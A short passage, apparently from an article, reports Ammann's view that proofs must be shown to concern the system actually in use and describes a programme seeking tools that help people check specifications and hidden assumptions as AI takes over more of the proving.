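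Ammann also accepts that a regulator or another company needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system actually in use. As AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore looking for tools that help with this checking by showing people counterexamples and hidden assumptions.
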